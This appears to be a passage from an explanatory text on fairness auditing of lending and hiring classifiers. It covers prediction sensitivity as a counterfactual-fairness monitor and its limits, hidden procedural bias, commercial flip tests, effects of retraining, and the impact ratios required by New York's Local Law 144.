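An audit before launch covers the records the auditor had at the time, but new applicants may be unlike any of them. Maughan and colleagues therefore propose prediction sensitivity, a number that a company can calculate as it makes each decision. The number is meant to approximate counterfactual fairness without a causal model.

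To see where it comes from, suppose that changing a person's protected attribute would shift each feature xⱼ by Δⱼ. If the shifts are small, the classifier's score F changes by about

Σⱼ (∂F/∂xⱼ) · Δⱼ,

where ∂F/∂xⱼ is how much the score changes per unit of the feature. The company can calculate these slopes from the classifier, but it needs a causal model to know the shifts. Maughan and colleagues use a substitute. They train a second model, which will be called G here, to predict the protected attribute from the record, and they use its slopes as weights:

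PS(x) = Σⱼ |∂G/∂xⱼ| · |∂F/∂xⱼ|

The result is large when the features that most affect the score also reveal the protected attribute. The company needs people's protected attributes to train G, but not to score a new applicant. Before launch, it records the average sensitivity on test data. The monitor raises an alarm when a decision's sensitivity is far above that average, and a person or a backup rule then takes over.

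Maughan and colleagues acknowledge that G may pick up non-causal correlations, which leads to false alarms. They argue that the method won't miss unfair decisions as long as G captures the correlations correctly and the slopes are smooth. The smoothness condition is important. Suppose the lender from the loan example uses a steep but smooth score, 1/(1 + e^(44 − X)), where X is income in thousands, and approves scores of at least 0.5. Suppose G's slope is always −0.05, so each extra thousand makes an applicant 5 percentage points less likely to be a woman. Each woman in the table would have earned 10 thousand more as a man.

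| Woman's income | Her score | Her score as a man | Would the decision change? | Prediction sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.0001 | 0.73 | yes | 0.000006 |
| 43 | 0.27 | 1.00 | yes | 0.0098 |
| 45 | 0.73 | 1.00 | no | 0.0098 |

The monitor would flag the third woman but not the first. At 35 the score is almost flat, so its slope there can't be used to detect the jump further up. In this example, prediction sensitivity mostly measures how close someone is to the threshold. If a lender used a hard cut-off and no smooth score, prediction sensitivity would be zero for nearly everyone.

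Prediction sensitivity can also make a fair prediction look highly sensitive because it adds absolute values. In the red-car example, the insurer's repaired prediction X − A is counterfactually fair because the correction for race cancels the effect of race on car colour, but prediction sensitivity adds the sizes of the two effects. The features also need a common scale because the result depends on their units. If the lender records income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, both slopes become a thousand times smaller and income's contribution becomes a million times smaller.

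### How well the alarm works

Nobody knows which real decisions violate counterfactual fairness, so Maughan and colleagues used disagreement between two classifiers as a proxy. They trained one on ordinary data and the other on data they had altered to remove bias. When the classifiers disagreed about someone, the researchers counted the first one's decision as unfair. They then checked whether prediction sensitivity was higher for those people.

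For synthetic data, they could build the unbiased version directly, and the method separated the two groups well. For real data, they added a copy of each record with the protected attribute flipped and the outcome unchanged. The table shows how often a randomly chosen "unfair" decision had a higher sensitivity than a randomly chosen "fair" one, where guessing would give 50%. The figures are averages over 30 runs on the original test data. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

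| Data and attribute | After 10 epochs | After 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 57.4% | 69.8% |
| Adult, race | 57.5% | 66.7% |
| COMPAS, sex | 77.7% | 76.4% |
| COMPAS, race | 79.2% | 74.8% |

These results are better than chance, but a monitor with this accuracy would raise many false alarms. Suppose 5% of 10,000 decisions are unfair, and the company sets a threshold that catches 60% of them but also flags 30% of the fair ones, which is within the range of performance in the table. The monitor would catch 300 unfair decisions and raise 2,850 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct.

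Maughan and colleagues acknowledge that their real-data benchmark flips only the protected attribute and leaves its proxies unchanged, so the supposedly fair classifier can still discriminate through them. The benchmark therefore can't show whether prediction sensitivity detects proxy discrimination, and detecting it is the method's main advantage over a flip. Two classifiers also tend to disagree about borderline cases, where slopes are steep anyway, so comparing the method with the classifier's slope alone would show how much the information about protected attributes adds.

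Calculating the slopes requires access to the classifier's internals, so journalists and other outsiders can't use the method. Ngong, Maughan and Near (2022) concede in *Prediction Sensitivity*, a summary of the research for a general audience, that companies may have little incentive to use it themselves.

### The same decision for different reasons

Flipping a protected attribute can leave a classifier's decision unchanged but change how the classifier reached it. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* gives the example of two similar applicants who both get a loan, one mainly because of credit score and income, the other mainly because of employment history and collateral. The paper calls this hidden procedural bias.

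The method measures inconsistency by pairing each person with a real person from the other group who had the same recorded outcome and similar finances. It then uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to each person's classifier score. It treats each person's list of contributions as a vector, scales it to length 1, and takes half the distance between the tips of the pair's two vectors as the inconsistency score. This score runs from 0, for the same mix of features, to 1, for opposite mixes. A score of 0.56 corresponds to an angle of 68 degrees between the vectors.

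On German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 borrowers, an ordinary neural network gave 68% of people the same decision as their counterpart but for different reasons. Three methods meant to equalise error rates raised this share to about 90%, while training with a penalty on the inconsistency score reduced it to 17%. On American mortgage records from 2024, the penalty reduced the share from 51% to 1%.

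Some of this inconsistency probably comes from the matching. Suppose a lender adds income and savings with equal weight for everyone. If one applicant is above average only in income and the counterpart only in savings, their contributions differ, with an inconsistency score of 0.71, even though the lender applied the same rule to both. Close matching on finances reduces this problem, but the method does not match the other features. In the paper's synthetic data, the true outcome depended only on financial features unrelated to group, yet the ordinary network still put 39% of people in the suspicious category.

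The scores on German Credit may also be low because the classifier approves everyone, which is consistent but no use to a lender. In a version trained only for accuracy and consistency, the gap in error rates was zero and the F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, was 0.8235. A classifier that approves everyone gets exactly these figures, because 70% of the people in the dataset are good credit risks.

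### Flip tests in commercial toolkits

Companies can also buy or download software that runs comparisons of this kind. Google's What-If Tool lets a user edit one person's record and see how the model's output changes. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify includes a "counterfactual fliptest", which compares each member of a disadvantaged group with the most similar members of the other group. Despite its name, it neither flips an attribute nor uses the optimal transport method called FlipTest. Its formula is

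FT = (F⁺ − F⁻) / n,

where F⁺ is the number of people in the disadvantaged group who were refused although their nearest neighbours were approved, F⁻ is the number in the opposite position, and n is the size of the group.

Because the formula subtracts one count from the other, it can hide a lot of unequal treatment. If 100 women do worse than similar men and 100 do better, the result is zero. The comparison also holds all else equal, so the original lender would pass.

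### When the classifier changes

An audit describes one version of a classifier. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and only 70% of the variables in the 2017–18 version remained in the version for 2020–21. Braun and colleagues tested the later version, so their figures may not apply to people the city investigated earlier.

Retraining can change the result of a flip for the same inputs, because the new model may give sex a different weight or combine it with other features. A company can run a fixed set of paired records through each version before release. This catches sudden changes with little effort, but the set needs new cases as the applicants change. Outside testers may not know that the system was updated, which is one reason the Italian audits repeated identical queries.

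After retraining a classifier, a company that monitors it with prediction sensitivity has to calculate a new baseline, because an alarm threshold that suited the old model may be far too high or too low for the new one. Even training for longer on the same data can change how well the monitor works, as the Adult results at 10 and 40 epochs show.

### What New York's audit law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is one of the few laws that require a bias audit of hiring software. If an automated tool substantially helps an employer decide whom to hire or promote, an independent auditor must have examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

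The audit consists mainly of group rates. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group.

The auditor of a tool that gives scores uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The calculation covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these. The law requires no attribute flip, name swap or causal model. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws still apply.

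Age isn't one of the audited categories. Suppose a company used the rule alleged in the iTutorGroup case and accepted everyone below its age cut-offs. If 5% of female applicants were 55 or older and 3% of male applicants were 60 or older, the company would accept 95% of women and 97% of men. The impact ratio for sex would be 0.98, so the published audit would look excellent even though the company automatically rejected every applicant at or above the cut-offs.
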